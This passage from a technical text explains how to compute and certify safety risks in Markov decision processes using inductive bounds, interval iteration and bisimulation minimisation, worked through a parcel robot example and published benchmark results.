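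Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) give an example in *Optimistic Value Iteration* where a tolerance of 0.05 leads to an error of 0.08, and point out that the tolerance has no formal relation to the error. The error can exceed the tolerance by much more. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 10⁻⁷ at each step, shuts down safely with the same probability and otherwise keeps running. The probability that it eventually breaks down is 0.5. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the usual default, value iteration stops after one round and reports 10⁻⁷. If the tolerance applies to the relative change instead, value iteration runs for almost a million rounds and reports about 0.083.

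### Inductive bounds

A safety claim needs an upper bound on the risk, and an inductive bound provides one. It is a function β with values between 0 and 1 that is 1 on every unsafe state and satisfies, in every other state,

β(s) ≥ min over a in A(s) of Σ_t P(s, a, t) β(t).

For the robot, one can check by hand that 0.05 in the corridor, 0.25 on the ledge, 0 at the dock and 1 in the pit is an inductive bound:

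| State | β | Expected next value if fast | Expected next value if careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.05 | 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 | 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
| Ledge | 0.25 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24 |
| Dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each row, the smaller of the two expected values is at most β, so the minimal risk in the corridor is at most 0.05, which is close to the true value.

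The check is sufficient because value iteration from zero never exceeds β. The starting values v₀ are at most β in every state. Raising the inputs to a round never lowers its results, so if v_k is at most β, then v_{k+1} is at most the result of the same round applied to β, which is at most β by the inequality above. The limit is therefore also at most β. Hartmanns and Kaminski call this principle Park induction. It applies whether the values in β were computed or guessed.

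The check also yields a policy. If in each state s the agent takes an action whose expected next value is at most β(s), its risk from s is at most β(s). For the robot, this policy means being careful in every state.

A valid upper bound need not be inductive. If the ledge's value were 0.3 instead of 0.25, every value would still be at least the true minimal risk, but the corridor would fail the check because the expected next value of a careful step would be 0.055, which is more than the corridor's own value. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that raising a single value can break a correct certificate.

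A bound on the maximal risk requires the inequality to hold for every action, not only the best one. The values 0.15 in the corridor, 0.4 on the ledge, 0 at the dock and 1 in the pit pass this check, so every policy is safe at p = 0.15.

Proving that no policy is safe requires a lower bound on the minimal risk, and reversing the inequality does not guarantee one. Assigning 1 to all four states satisfies the reversed inequality, but the robot's minimal risk in the corridor is less than 1. This happens because the dock leads only to itself, so any value is consistent there. In general, the equations for the risks can have several solutions, and the true risks are the smallest solution.

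Chatterjee and colleagues solve this by giving each state a second number, a bound on its distance from the unsafe states. A finite distance proves that every policy has some chance of reaching an unsafe state, and every state with an infinite distance must get the value 0. For the robot, the distances are 0 in the pit, 1 on the ledge, 2 in the corridor and infinity at the dock. With the dock at 0, the values 0.045 in the corridor and 0.23 on the ledge satisfy the reversed inequality, because the best actions have higher expected next values, 0.0455 and 0.236. The minimal risk in the corridor is therefore at least 0.045, so no policy is safe at p = 0.04.

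### Computing tight bounds

Interval iteration runs a second value iteration from above, starting at 1. The dock again needs attention, because it would keep the value 1 forever and the corridor's upper value would never fall. An analysis of the transition graph therefore first finds the states from which some policy can avoid the unsafe states entirely, and sets their value to 0. For the robot in the corridor, the two iterations then give:

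| Rounds | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0200 | 0.1200 |
| 4 | 0.0366 | 0.0796 |
| 6 | 0.0433 | 0.0603 |
| 8 | 0.0459 | 0.0526 |
| 10 | 0.0469 | 0.0496 |

Here the upper values after every round form an inductive bound. At p = 0.1, three rounds are enough to certify a safe policy because they bring the upper value to exactly 0.1. When computing maximal risk, interval iteration must also collapse end components, groups of states in which the agent can stay forever.

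Quatmann and Katoen, in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), derive bounds from probabilities over a limited number of steps. According to Hartmanns and Kaminski, this method needs the same model preparation as interval iteration but improves the values more in each round.

Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration first runs ordinary value iteration, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result. If one more round raises none of the guessed values, the guess is an inductive bound. After four rounds, adding 0.01 to the robot's values gives 0.0466 in the corridor and 0.234 on the ledge. The next round raises both, so this guess fails. After eight rounds, the same addition gives 0.0559 and 0.2459. The next round lowers these to 0.0525 and 0.2447, so this guess is an inductive bound.

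Hartmanns and Kaminski tested the method on 94 benchmark problems, half of them about reachability. It usually took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration, which gave wrong answers on some of the problems. In theory the method may never finish, but it finished on all of their benchmarks. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) presents a more recent variant, which guesses the value of a single state and uses value iteration on the rest of the model to determine whether the guess is an upper or a lower bound.

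Rounding can invalidate a certificate that would be correct in exact arithmetic. The corridor's inequality in the hand-checked example holds with equality, so any upward error on its right-hand side would break it. Chatterjee and colleagues found that ordinary rounding usually breaks the inequalities that interval iteration is supposed to guarantee. One of their remedies is to round upwards when iterating from above and downwards when iterating from below. They then check the resulting certificate in exact arithmetic with a program they have formally proved correct. Such checks also exposed bugs in their own code during development.

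### Checking a lifted bound on the original

An inductive bound on the quotient can be lifted to the original by giving each state the value of its block. When the abstraction is exact, the lifted bound is also inductive, because merged states have the same expected next values. If the engineer isn't sure that the abstraction is exact, they can check the lifted bound on the original, one state at a time. If the bound passes, it is valid even if the abstraction is not exact.

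In the laden variant, the four-block map is not a safety abstraction, because a careful step on the ledge leads to the pit with probability 0.3 if the robot has a parcel. If the engineer uses the map anyway and lifts the bound with 0.05 in the corridor and 0.25 on the ledge, seven of the eight states pass. The state with the laden robot on the ledge fails, because its best action has an expected next value of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335, which exceeds 0.25. The lifted bound is indeed wrong, since the true minimal risk from the start is about 0.059, not 0.05 or less.

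A looser bound can still be constant on the four blocks. With 0.07 in the corridor and 0.35 on the ledge, all eight states pass. The state closest to failing is again the laden robot on the ledge, where 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.349, just below 0.35. So the engineer gets a valid bound of 0.07 even though the merge was wrong.

This check needs the original model's transition probabilities and must visit every original state, so it can't be used if the original is unknown or too large to enumerate. It still takes much less computation than solving the original, because it needs one pass over the states instead of many. A program can also generate the states one by one without storing the whole model.

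### Which properties carry over

PCTL*, an extension of PCTL, can combine several conditions on the same run. The formula P≤0.15(F unsafe), where F means "at some point", is true in a state if the probability of reaching an unsafe state from there is at most 0.15 under every policy. Negation changes "every policy" to "some policy", so ¬P>0.1(F unsafe) is true if some policy keeps this probability to at most 0.1.

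Formulas can also contain other probability formulas. With G for "at every step", as in LTL, the formula

P≥0.7(G P≤0.3(F unsafe))

is true if, under every policy, the agent avoids all states with a maximal risk above 0.3 with probability at least 0.7. It is true for the robot in the corridor, because the ledge has a maximal risk of 0.4 and the robot reaches it with probability at most 0.3.

A safety abstraction preserves every PCTL* formula over the labels it keeps. The proof starts with the innermost probability formula and works outwards. Because corresponding policies produce the same traces with the same probabilities, the innermost formula has the same truth value in every state of a block. One can therefore treat it as an additional label without splitting any block, and repeat the argument for the next formula outwards.

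The quotient does not preserve properties that depend on dropped labels. For the parcel robot, it cannot express "the robot reaches the dock with a parcel", let alone give its probability. It does not preserve rewards either, even when two policies have the same risk. The policy that goes fast on the ledge only with a parcel delivers one to the dock with probability 0.465. Its averaged counterpart, run on the real robot, does so with probability 0.455, because it sometimes goes fast without a parcel and slowly with one.

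In a Markov chain, states that satisfy exactly the same formulas are bisimilar, even when only PCTL formulas are considered, as *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* reports from earlier work. Bisimulation therefore already merges all states in a chain that satisfy the same formulas.

With choices, the answer is no. The paper's counterexample has two states, s and r, which lead to three differently labelled end states, here called red, green and blue. State r has one more option than s:

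| Option | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| In s and r | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| In s and r | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Only in r | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

r's extra option never gives a new minimum or maximum probability for any single colour or pair of colours, so s and r satisfy the same PCTL* formulas. But they are not bisimilar, because s would have to mix its two options equally to match the extra option's probability of red, and that mixture gives green a probability of 0.35 instead of 0.3.

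The example also separates PCTL from PCTL* if the colours are no longer final. Suppose red stays red with probability 0.6 and blue stays blue with probability 0.5, both otherwise move to a fourth state, and green always moves there. The two shared options give probabilities of 0.38 and 0.35 of being red or blue in both of the next two steps, but the extra option gives 0.39. A PCTL* formula requiring this probability to be at most 0.38 is therefore true in s and false in r, although the two states still satisfy the same PCTL formulas.

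The paper defines relations looser than bisimulation that match PCTL and PCTL* exactly. These relations compare only the maximum and minimum probabilities of reaching sets of states. An MDP may therefore have a model smaller than its bisimulation quotient that still preserves every PCTL* formula.

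## Computing the smallest exact abstraction by splitting blocks

Partition refinement is an algorithm that finds the smallest safety abstraction without guessing which details are irrelevant. It starts with the largest blocks that the labels and enabled actions allow, then splits them wherever the three merging conditions fail. For the parcel robot, a designer can guess that the parcel is irrelevant and check the guess against the same conditions, but guessing is less reliable in a model with millions of states.

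### The algorithm

1. Put two states in the same block if they have the same label and the same enabled actions.
2. Choose a block C, called the splitter.
3. For every state s and every action a enabled in s, compute P(s, a, C), the probability of entering C. Divide each block so that two states stay together only if these probabilities agree for every action.
4. Return to step 2 with another splitter, and stop when no block splits any other block or itself.

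Each split adds at least one block, and a model with n states has at most n blocks, so the algorithm stops after at most n − 1 splits. At that point, all three merging conditions hold, so the result is a safety abstraction.

The final partition is also the coarsest safety abstraction, meaning that it merges any two states that some safety abstraction merges. To prove this, take any safety abstraction and two states s and s′ that it merges. Step 1 keeps them together because they have equal labels and enabled actions. Suppose that the algorithm has not yet separated any pair that the abstraction merges. Every current block, including C, is then a union of the abstraction's blocks. P(s, a, C) is the sum of the probabilities of entering the abstraction's blocks that make up C, and each of these probabilities is the same for s′. Step 3 therefore also keeps s and s′ together, and by induction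 the algorithm never separates them. The order of splitters can thus change the running time but not the final blocks.

Step 3 compares actions by name. Under the looser definition that ignores action names, an algorithm has to compare whole distributions, because testing one splitter at a time can miss a difference. Suppose the three actions of a state s lead to blocks X, Y and Z with probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and those of a state t with probabilities (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). In both states, the probabilities of reaching any single block are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 across the three actions, yet no action of s matches any action of t. If the minimal risks in X, Y and Z are 0, 0.5 and 1, the minimal risk is 0.35 in s and 0.25 in t.

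### Splitting the robot's states

The parcel robot can take both actions everywhere, so step 1 gives two blocks: the two pit states and the six others. With the pit as splitter, the ledge separates from the corridor and the dock, because the robot can fall directly only from the ledge, with probability 0.4 if it goes fast and 0.2 if it is careful. With the ledge as splitter, the corridor separates from the dock, because only a robot in the corridor can move to the ledge. Laden and unladen robots at the same location have the same probabilities for each splitter, so their states stay together and four blocks remain.

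In the laden variant, where a laden robot on the ledge falls with probability 0.3 if it is careful, the pit already separates the two ledge states:

| Stage | Blocks in the original example | Blocks in the laden variant |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pit; all other positions | pit; all other positions |
| After splitting on the pit | pit; ledge; corridor and dock | pit; unladen ledge; laden ledge; corridor and dock |
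| After splitting on the ledge (laden ledge in the variant) | pit; ledge; corridor; dock | pit; unladen ledge; laden ledge; unladen corridor; laden corridor; dock |

If the algorithm used the unladen ledge as the first splitter in the variant, it would separate only the unladen corridor. Neither a laden robot in the corridor nor a robot at the dock ever reaches the unladen ledge, so these states would stay together until the algorithm used the laden ledge as the splitter. It would produce the same six blocks after one more pass.

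A finer starting partition can save passes. Mohagheghi and Salehi describe one that groups states by their distance to the target, meaning the fewest steps in which they can reach it. This is valid because equivalent states always have the same distance. In the original robot example, the distance to the pit is 0 in the pit, 1 on the ledge, 2 in the corridor and infinite at the dock, so this grouping already gives the final four blocks.

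### Running time

Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, cite Christel Baier's work of 1996 for the result that computing probabilistic bisimulation takes only polynomial time. Later algorithms lowered the bound. For a model with n states and m transitions, the worst-case times are proportional to the following:

| Algorithm | Models | Bound |
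|---|---|---|
| Baier, Engelen and Majster-Cederbaum (2000) | MDPs | m · n · (log m + log n) |
| Derisavi, Hermanns and Sanders (2003) | Markov chains | m · log n |
| Groote, Rivera Verduzco and de Vink (2018) | MDPs | m · log(m + n) |

The 2003 bound comes from *Bisimulation Minimisation Mostly Speeds Up Probabilistic Model Checking* (Katoen, Kemna and colleagues, 2007). The bound requires splay trees, a kind of balanced search tree. Katoen and colleagues note that red-black trees, another kind, are often slightly faster in practice despite a worse theoretical bound. The bounds for MDPs come from Mohagheghi and Salehi.

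The logarithm comes from skipping the largest part of each block that splits. Suppose that C has already served as a splitter and then breaks into several parts. All but one of these parts must also serve as splitters. The algorithm can skip the last one because the probability of entering it equals the probability of entering C minus the probabilities of entering the other parts, and these probabilities are the same for all states in the same block. If the algorithm always skips the largest part, every new splitter is at most half the size of the block it came from. Each state therefore belongs to a splitter only about log₂ n times, or 20 times in a model with a million states, and each time the algorithm examines only the transitions into that state.

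For their 2023 tests, Mohagheghi and Salehi implemented the 2018 algorithm in the model checker PRISM and compared it with Storm, a model checker that used the algorithm from 2000. On Coin, a 7.8-million-state model of a randomised agreement protocol, their program took 6.1 seconds and Storm took 1,178. The two programs differ in other ways, so the algorithm may not explain the whole gap.

### Choosing splitters and guessing the blocks

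Using a large block as a splitter can waste work. If the block later breaks into parts, the algorithm must use most of the parts as splitters too, and these may make all the distinctions that the large block made and more. Mohagheghi and Salehi therefore tested two alternatives to the random order of the 2018 algorithm. One uses the smallest block first. The other, where possible, uses each block before its predecessors, the blocks from which the agent can enter it. In a model without cycles, the second order takes time proportional to the model's size.

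They measured these times, in seconds, on a 1.6 GHz Intel processor with 8 GB of memory:

| Model | Random order | Before predecessors | Smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf (devices choosing network addresses) | 13.3 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| FireWire (choosing a leader on a data bus) | 13.6 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Coin | 5.5 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Israeli-Jalfon (a self-stabilising ring of processes) | 17.6 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
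| Wlan (a wireless network) | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

With a random order, each state belonged to a splitter more than twice on average in most models. With the smallest block first, the average was usually about one or less. According to the paper's abstract, the new techniques reduce running time by an order of magnitude on average, but the gain over a random order was often closer to a factor of two. The paper's other improvement, replacing the sorting of probabilities with a hash table, made little difference.

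*Improving Probabilistic Bisimulation for MDPs Using Machine Learning* (Mohagheghi and Salehi, 2023) tries to predict the blocks before splitting starts. Many benchmark models come from a short program with a parameter, such as the range of a counter. The method builds small versions of the model, computes the exact blocks for each, and trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to predict a state's block from its variables. In a small Coin model, for example, certain pairs of states are equivalent if their counters add up to 16. The larger model has the same pattern with a larger sum. Partition refinement then starts from the predicted blocks.

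Refinement can split blocks that the prediction made too large, but it can't reunite equivalent states that the prediction separated, and their separation may cause other equivalent states to be separated too. Suppose the classifier separates the laden and unladen dock states in the original robot example. The two corridor states then have different probabilities of reaching each dock state, so refinement separates them, and it separates the two ledge states as well. Only the pit states still share a block, which leaves seven blocks instead of four. The result is still a valid safety abstraction with the right risks, but it is hardly smaller than the original model.

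Compared with the paper's standard PRISM implementation, the predictions cut the time from 21.4 to 4.0 seconds on Zeroconf, from 13.0 to 7.6 on FireWire and from 7.2 to 6.4 on Coin. They raised it from 1.4 to 2.6 seconds on Wlan and from 2.2 to 3.6 on the file-transfer protocol Brp. The paper does not say whether these times include training. On the same Zeroconf, FireWire and Coin models, the smallest-first times in the table above are all shorter than the times with predictions. The comparison is rough because the smallest-first times exclude writing the result to a file, but it gives little reason to prefer a classifier to a better order of splitters.

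### Does minimisation save time?

Kiefer and Tang (2024), in *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, describe computing the quotient as fast in practice and as a backbone of PRISM and Storm. Whether it saves time overall depends on how long the original model would take to check. Katoen and colleagues measured this in 2007 for Markov chains, on a 2.66 GHz Pentium 4 with 1 GB of memory:

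| Model | States | Blocks | Checking the original | Minimising, then checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds, an anonymity protocol | 2,464,168 | 221 | 20.6 s | 4.2 s |
| Peer-to-peer download | 1,048,576 | 792 | 22.0 s | 10.2 s |
| Leader election | 196,622 | 10 | 0.165 s | 0.175 s |
| Mutual exclusion | 308,800 | 18,501 | 0.84 s | 3.0 s |

Leader election has the largest reduction in the table, but minimising it saves no time because checking the original takes so few iterations. The mutual exclusion model has many transitions for its size, which makes splitting slow. Minimisation saves the most time when the later analysis is slow. For a version of Crowds with limits on both steps and rewards, it cut the total time from 86 minutes to 0.16 seconds. Earlier studies of models without probabilities had found that minimising usually took longer than checking the original. Katoen and colleagues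 explain the difference by noting that probabilistic checking takes longer, while probabilities make splitting only slightly slower.

They also tested a starting partition for a single reachability question. It puts all states that can't reach the target in one block and all states that are certain to reach it in another, whatever their labels. On a model of a server that polls 15 stations in turn, with 737,280 states, ordinary minimisation merged nothing, while starting from this partition left 45 blocks and cut the total time from 32.1 to 0.58 seconds. The resulting model is valid only for that question. If the question has a time limit, the states that are certain to reach the target can't all share a block, because some may need more steps than others.

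For MDPs there is less evidence. PRISM could not minimise MDPs in 2023, so Mohagheghi and Salehi used their own extension of it:

| Model | States | Blocks | Total time with minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wlan | 12.8 million | 72,006 | less than 40% of the original |
| Coin | 7.8 million | 112,575 | about a tenth |
| Israeli-Jalfon | 2.1 million | 50,964 | about half |
| Mer (resource sharing on a Mars rover) | 29.5 million | 2.8 million | longer |
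| Zeroconf | 5.8 million | 2.2 million | about the same with smallest blocks first, longer with random order |
| FireWire | 11.6 million | 5.3 million | about 30% shorter |

The sizes are for the largest version of each model tested, while the times summarise several versions. Minimisation can save little time on Mer, where more than 60% of the states are targets that value iteration skips anyway, or on Zeroconf, where value iteration converges quickly. The comparison may overstate the benefit of minimisation in everyday use, because Mohagheghi and Salehi switched off the usual graph analysis that identifies states with probability 0 or 1 before value iteration.

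More recent measurements with Storm found smaller effects. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) averages 30 runs per benchmark and finds that minimisation speeds up Storm on 14 properties. In one benchmark, minimisation alone reduced the time from 1,064.97 to 1,058.30 seconds, while combining it with path shortcutting reduced the time to 493.48 seconds. According to the paper, the effects are probably smaller because many states in these Markov chains are not equivalent to any other state.

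A safety engineer can use the same quotient to check every rule about its labels, so minimising the model once may be worthwhile even if the first check takes longer as a result.

### Rounding errors can separate equivalent states

Step 3 checks whether two probabilities are equal, but computers usually store probabilities as rounded numbers. In the original robot example, an unladen robot that is careful in the corridor reaches the ledge unladen with probability 0.7 × 0.1 and laden with probability 0.3 × 0.1. The total should be 0.1, the same as for a laden robot, but ordinary eight-byte floating-point arithmetic gives 0.09999999999999999.

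A strict test for equality therefore separates the two corridor states. A careful robot on the ledge returns to the corridor with any parcel it is carrying, so the two ledge states now lead to different blocks and separate too. The algorithm ends with six blocks instead of four because of an error of about 10⁻¹⁷. These six blocks still satisfy the merging conditions, so the risks stay correct, but half of the reduction is lost. Treating nearly equal probabilities as equal would restore the four blocks, but it could also merge states with slightly different risks.

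Exact fractions avoid rounding errors but use more memory. In the 2023 tests, the verification tool mCRL2, which uses exact fractions, needed 45.2 seconds and 7.2 GB for a Coin model. The PRISM extension, which uses rounded numbers, needed 4.1 seconds and 1.1 GB for the same model. Mohagheghi and Salehi attribute the extra memory to the fractions.

Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the probabilities are estimates. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) points out that even an infinitesimal change in one transition probability can make equivalent states no longer equivalent. Fatmi and colleagues therefore study a stricter equivalence for Markov chains, which merges two states only if they remain equivalent for all possible probabilities on the existing transitions. Their algorithm ignores the probabilities and keeps two different states together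 only if they have the same label and every successor of one is still equivalent to every successor of the other.

For a robot that is always careful, this gives the same six blocks as the laden variant, because some choice of probabilities would make the parcel matter on the ledge. Fatmi and colleagues prove that if two states remain equivalent under all sufficiently small changes, they remain equivalent under all changes that add no transitions, so allowing only small changes would not merge any more states. They tested the method in PRISM on 151 benchmark Markov chains with up to 14 million states. It was generally at least as fast as ordinary bisimulation, and in half of the cases it produced the same reduced model.

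### The full model comes first

Partition refinement needs every state and transition of the original model before it can start splitting blocks. For the robot that can collect 40 coins, it would have to list about 3.3 trillion states to find an abstraction with three. Memory usually runs out on much smaller models. The largest Mer model took up 2.9 GB in the 2023 tests, and all three tools ran out of memory on larger versions of CSMA, a model of computers sharing a network cable.

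Decision diagrams, which store many similar states together as a compact graph, ease this limit. According to *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), Storm can minimise a model in this form, and the quotient is often small enough to list state by state. In the 2023 tests, Storm could therefore continue on large FireWire and Wlan models for which mCRL2 ran out of memory, but it was about a thousand times slower than the PRISM extension on these two families.

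Another option is to simplify the program that describes the model before generating any states. *Out of Control* (2020) does this by removing parts of the program's control flow. In its three comparisons, this was faster than Storm's bisimulation, which had to process large lists of states, and using both methods gave a smaller model than using either alone.

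## Deriving an abstraction from the structure of the environment

Engineers usually get an environment as a program or a simulator, rather than as a list of states. Its state consists of variables, such as a position, a battery level and a yes/no variable for each coin. If the program's rules show that some of these variables can't affect whether an accident happens, an engineer can leave them out and build the small model without generating the large one.

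### Projection

A projection keeps some of the variables and drops the rest. The abstract state is the list of kept values, so each block contains all the states that agree on them. The projection is a safety abstraction if the current values of the kept variables determine

- the label;
- the enabled actions;
- for each action, the joint distribution of the kept variables' next values.

These are the three merging conditions in another form. The system enters a block when the kept variables take a particular combination of values, so the last condition gives merged states the same probability of entering each block. Dropped variables may depend on kept ones. For example, the parcel robot finds parcels only in the corridor, but its movements never depend on the parcel, so projecting onto its position is exact.

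The distribution has to be joint because separate distributions omit correlations between variables, which can affect safety. Suppose a vehicle falls when both its wheels slip in the same step. Each wheel slips with probability 0.1, whatever the weather. On dry ground the wheels slip independently, so both slip with probability 0.01. On ice they always slip together, so both slip with probability 0.1. If we compared only the separate distributions, we would drop the weather and merge states whose risks of a fall in the next step differ by a factor of ten.

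Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a projection for a media-streaming task in their paper on robust shielding. At each step the agent fills a buffer quickly or slowly, with a penalty whenever the buffer is empty. Its choice also changes a danger level, which should stay at 20 or below throughout a 100-step episode. Fast filling raises the danger level by one with probability 0.8, and slow filling with probability 0.4. The buffer does not affect the danger level, so the safety model includes only the danger level and the time, which reduces the number of states from 44,440 to 2,222.

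### Finding the variables to keep

An engineer can find a suitable set of variables by tracing dependencies through the program:

1. Start with the variables that determine the labels or the enabled actions.
2. For each variable in the set, add every variable that the program uses to determine its next value. This includes variables in conditions, in probabilities and in any random draw that affects several variables at once.
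3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

The set is then closed, which means the program can generate the next values of the kept variables, including any correlation between them, without using a dropped variable. All the conditions for a projection therefore hold. The amount of work depends on the length of the program, not on the number of states. For the robot that can collect 40 coins, the procedure examines 41 variables instead of 3.3 trillion states.

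Step 2 must also count dependencies on variables that appear in conditions. *Out of Control* uses a simpler definition, in which x depends on y if some assignment to x has y on its right-hand side. That is enough for the paper's purpose, but not for projection. In the laden variant of the robot example, the program could contain the rule "if the robot is on the ledge with a parcel and is careful, set the position to pit with probability 0.3 and to corridor with probability 0.7". Both assignments use constants, and the parcel appears only in the condition. An engineer who looked only at assignments would drop the parcel and compute the wrong risks.

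The closed set can be larger than necessary. For the original parcel robot, it contains only the position, which gives the same four states as the coarsest abstraction. In the laden variant, however, the position depends on the parcel, so the procedure keeps both variables and all eight states, although six blocks are enough. A projection keeps or drops a variable everywhere, so it can't keep the parcel in the corridor and on the ledge but drop it in the pit and at the dock.

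A dependency in the program may also have no effect on the probabilities. If a programmer writes separate rules for laden and unladen robots but gives both the same probabilities, the procedure still keeps the parcel variable. In other cases, only a combination of variables matters. Two robots that must not collide on a circular track of 20 cells have 400 pairs of positions, but if they move the same way everywhere on the track, the 20 possible clockwise distances from one to the other are enough. The procedure finds this smaller model only if the program describes the state by one position and the distance.

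The risks are still correct with the extra states. Partition refinement can merge these states, and it finds the same smallest abstraction as it would on the full model.

### Dropping the coins in Pac-Man

In their earlier paper on probabilistic shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues apply a projection to a version of the video game Pac-Man. The agent steers Pac-Man through a maze on a 15 by 19 grid, collects coins worth 1 each and must avoid a single ghost. Every position has a coin, so the number of states is enormous. The safety model ignores the coins and keeps the positions and directions of Pac-Man and the ghost.

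Even so, it has more than 100,000 states, because the possibilities for the two figures multiply. If each figure could be in any of 80 cells and face any of four directions, there would already be 102,400 combinations. Interval iteration can still handle a model of this size.

The later paper gives more detail for a smaller maze, with 28 free cells on a 7 by 10 grid. Its safety model has 4,624 states. Each represents up to 2^28 (about 268 million) coin arrangements, so the full model could have about 1.2 trillion states. The ghost moves towards Pac-Man with probability 0.4 and otherwise chooses at random among its other available moves, so its next position depends on Pac-Man's position but not on the coins. In a slippery version, Pac-Man makes a move other than the one requested with probability 0.1. This changes the transition probabilities but not which variables depend on which, so the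 same 4,624 states are enough.

### If the game ends with the last coin

Dropping the coins is exact only if they have no other effect on the game. In the earlier paper, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, but the paper does not state whether it also ends when Pac-Man has collected every coin. If the episode did end then, the coins would affect the risk. The rest of this argument is about that possibility and is not a finding of the paper.

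The ghost cannot catch Pac-Man after the episode ends, so Pac-Man is safer one step away from the last coin than in the same position with 50 coins left. The next positions depend on whether the game is over, which depends on every coin, so the closed set contains all the coins. Keeping only the number of remaining coins would not be exact either, because their locations affect how soon Pac-Man can collect them.

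If an engineer drops the coins from the model anyway, the modeled game continues after the last coin. This model can overestimate the risk of an accident but never underestimate it. Any policy for the endless game can also be used in the real game until the real game ends. Both games have the same moves with the same probabilities up to that point, so the policy is at least as likely to cause an accident in the endless game, where accidents can also happen later. The minimal risk of the real game is therefore no higher than that of the endless game. The same is true of the maximal risk, because any policy for the real game can be extended to the endless game with arbitrary moves.

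The error can be large enough to change a verdict. Let the parcel robot's episode end as soon as it picks up a parcel, which happens with probability 0.3 in each step that begins in the corridor. The minimal risks x in the corridor and y on the ledge then satisfy

x = 0.7 × min(0.3y, 0.5x + 0.1y) and y = min(0.4, 0.2 + 0.8x).

The solution is x = 7/297, or about 0.024, which is about half of the 1/21 from the four-state model. At p = 0.04 the robot has a safe policy, but an engineer who used the four-state model would conclude that it has none.

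A time limit also ends episodes early. Dropping the time from the media-streaming model would also overestimate the risk, but so badly that the model would be useless. Whatever the agent does, the danger level rises with probability at least 0.4 in each step, so an endless episode would eventually contain 21 increases in a row, and every policy would have a risk of 1.

Other hidden dependencies make the estimated risk too low. For example, if the ghost became faster as the coins ran out, a model based on its initial speed would underestimate the danger. An engineer therefore needs an argument for whether an inexact projection overestimates or underestimates the risk before relying on it.

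Endings and resets are easy to overlook because programmers often write them separately from the rules of movement. In two gridworlds in the earlier paper, the agent must avoid bombs, and the episode ends when it reaches certain rewarding zones, so these zones affect the risk of hitting a bomb. In the second gridworld, the zones' colours or locations vary at random. The paper lists 900 states for its 225 cells, which would fit a model that distinguishes four arrangements of the zones.

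### Merging states that differ only in irrelevant ways for reachability

An exact projection preserves the probabilities of whole traces. An engineer who needs only the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state can reduce the model further, sometimes in ways that violate the three merging conditions.

One transformation makes unsafe states absorbing by replacing every transition out of an unsafe state with a self-loop. Nothing that happens after the first violation can undo it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this step in a proof about the best safe policy in their paper on robust shielding.

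If somebody lifts the robot out of the pit after a fall and puts it back in the corridor with any parcel it was carrying, the two pit states in the laden variant lead to different corridor states. The smallest safety abstraction then has seven blocks instead of six. Making the pit absorbing allows the pit states to merge again. The reduced model still gives the right risk for every policy, even with a time limit, but it can't show how often the robot falls or how soon somebody rescues it.

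Only states that violate the specification may become absorbing. One rule in the robust-shielding paper allows the agent to step on a bomb if it reaches a medic within ten steps and stays there for one more step. If the bomb cells were absorbing, an agent that stepped on one could never reach the medic, so every step onto a bomb would violate the rule. The product of the 225 grid cells with the rule's automaton has 4,950 states, and the reduction applies only to those in which the automaton has detected a violation.

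The merge that Katoen and colleagues used for Markov chains, with one block for all states of risk 0 and another for all states of risk 1, also works for MDPs. Since an MDP has both minimal and maximal risks, there are four cases:

| Risk of the merged states | Meaning | What the merge preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal risk 0 | No policy can reach an unsafe state | Minimal and maximal risk |
| Minimal risk 0 | Some policy never reaches an unsafe state | Minimal risk only |
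| Minimal risk 1 | Every policy eventually reaches an unsafe state | Minimal and maximal risk |
| Maximal risk 1 | Some policy eventually reaches an unsafe state with certainty | Maximal risk only |

If the parcel robot can also "wait" in the corridor, its minimal risk there is 0, because it can wait forever. The corridor can therefore merge with the dock when only minimal risk is being calculated. The maximal risk in the corridor is still 0.12, and the merge would incorrectly change it to 0.

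The merge also removes the distinction between waiting and going fast. To restrict the robot's actions, an engineer can use the minimal risk of 0 for the corridor but still needs the original transitions to assess each action. As with Markov chains, the merged model generally does not preserve the probability of reaching a state within a time limit. It also does not preserve rewards.

### Eliminating control states

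Some states only record an intermediate stage of a calculation. In an example from *Out of Control*, a gambler starts with N/2 tokens, loses the game on reaching zero and wins on reaching N or more. In each round the gambler tosses a fair coin and loses one token on tails. On heads the gambler tosses again, losing one token on tails and gaining two on heads. The program needs a variable to record whether the second toss is due, so there are about 2N states.

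Bisimulation merges only the two winning states. But the chance of winning would be the same if each round were a single step with a 3/4 chance of losing one token and a 1/4 chance of gaining two. With N = 10,000, this change halves the number of states and reduces the total time from 18.6 seconds to about 4.

The paper's method automates such changes. It first unfolds a variable with few values, so that each value becomes a separate control location with its own rules. It then eliminates some locations by redirecting each incoming transition to the locations that could come next. It multiplies the probabilities along each combined path and keeps the assignments in their original order. It also rewrites the conditions of the later rules so that the program can check them one step earlier. It eliminates a location only if it has no transition to itself and contains neither the initial state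 nor a possible target.

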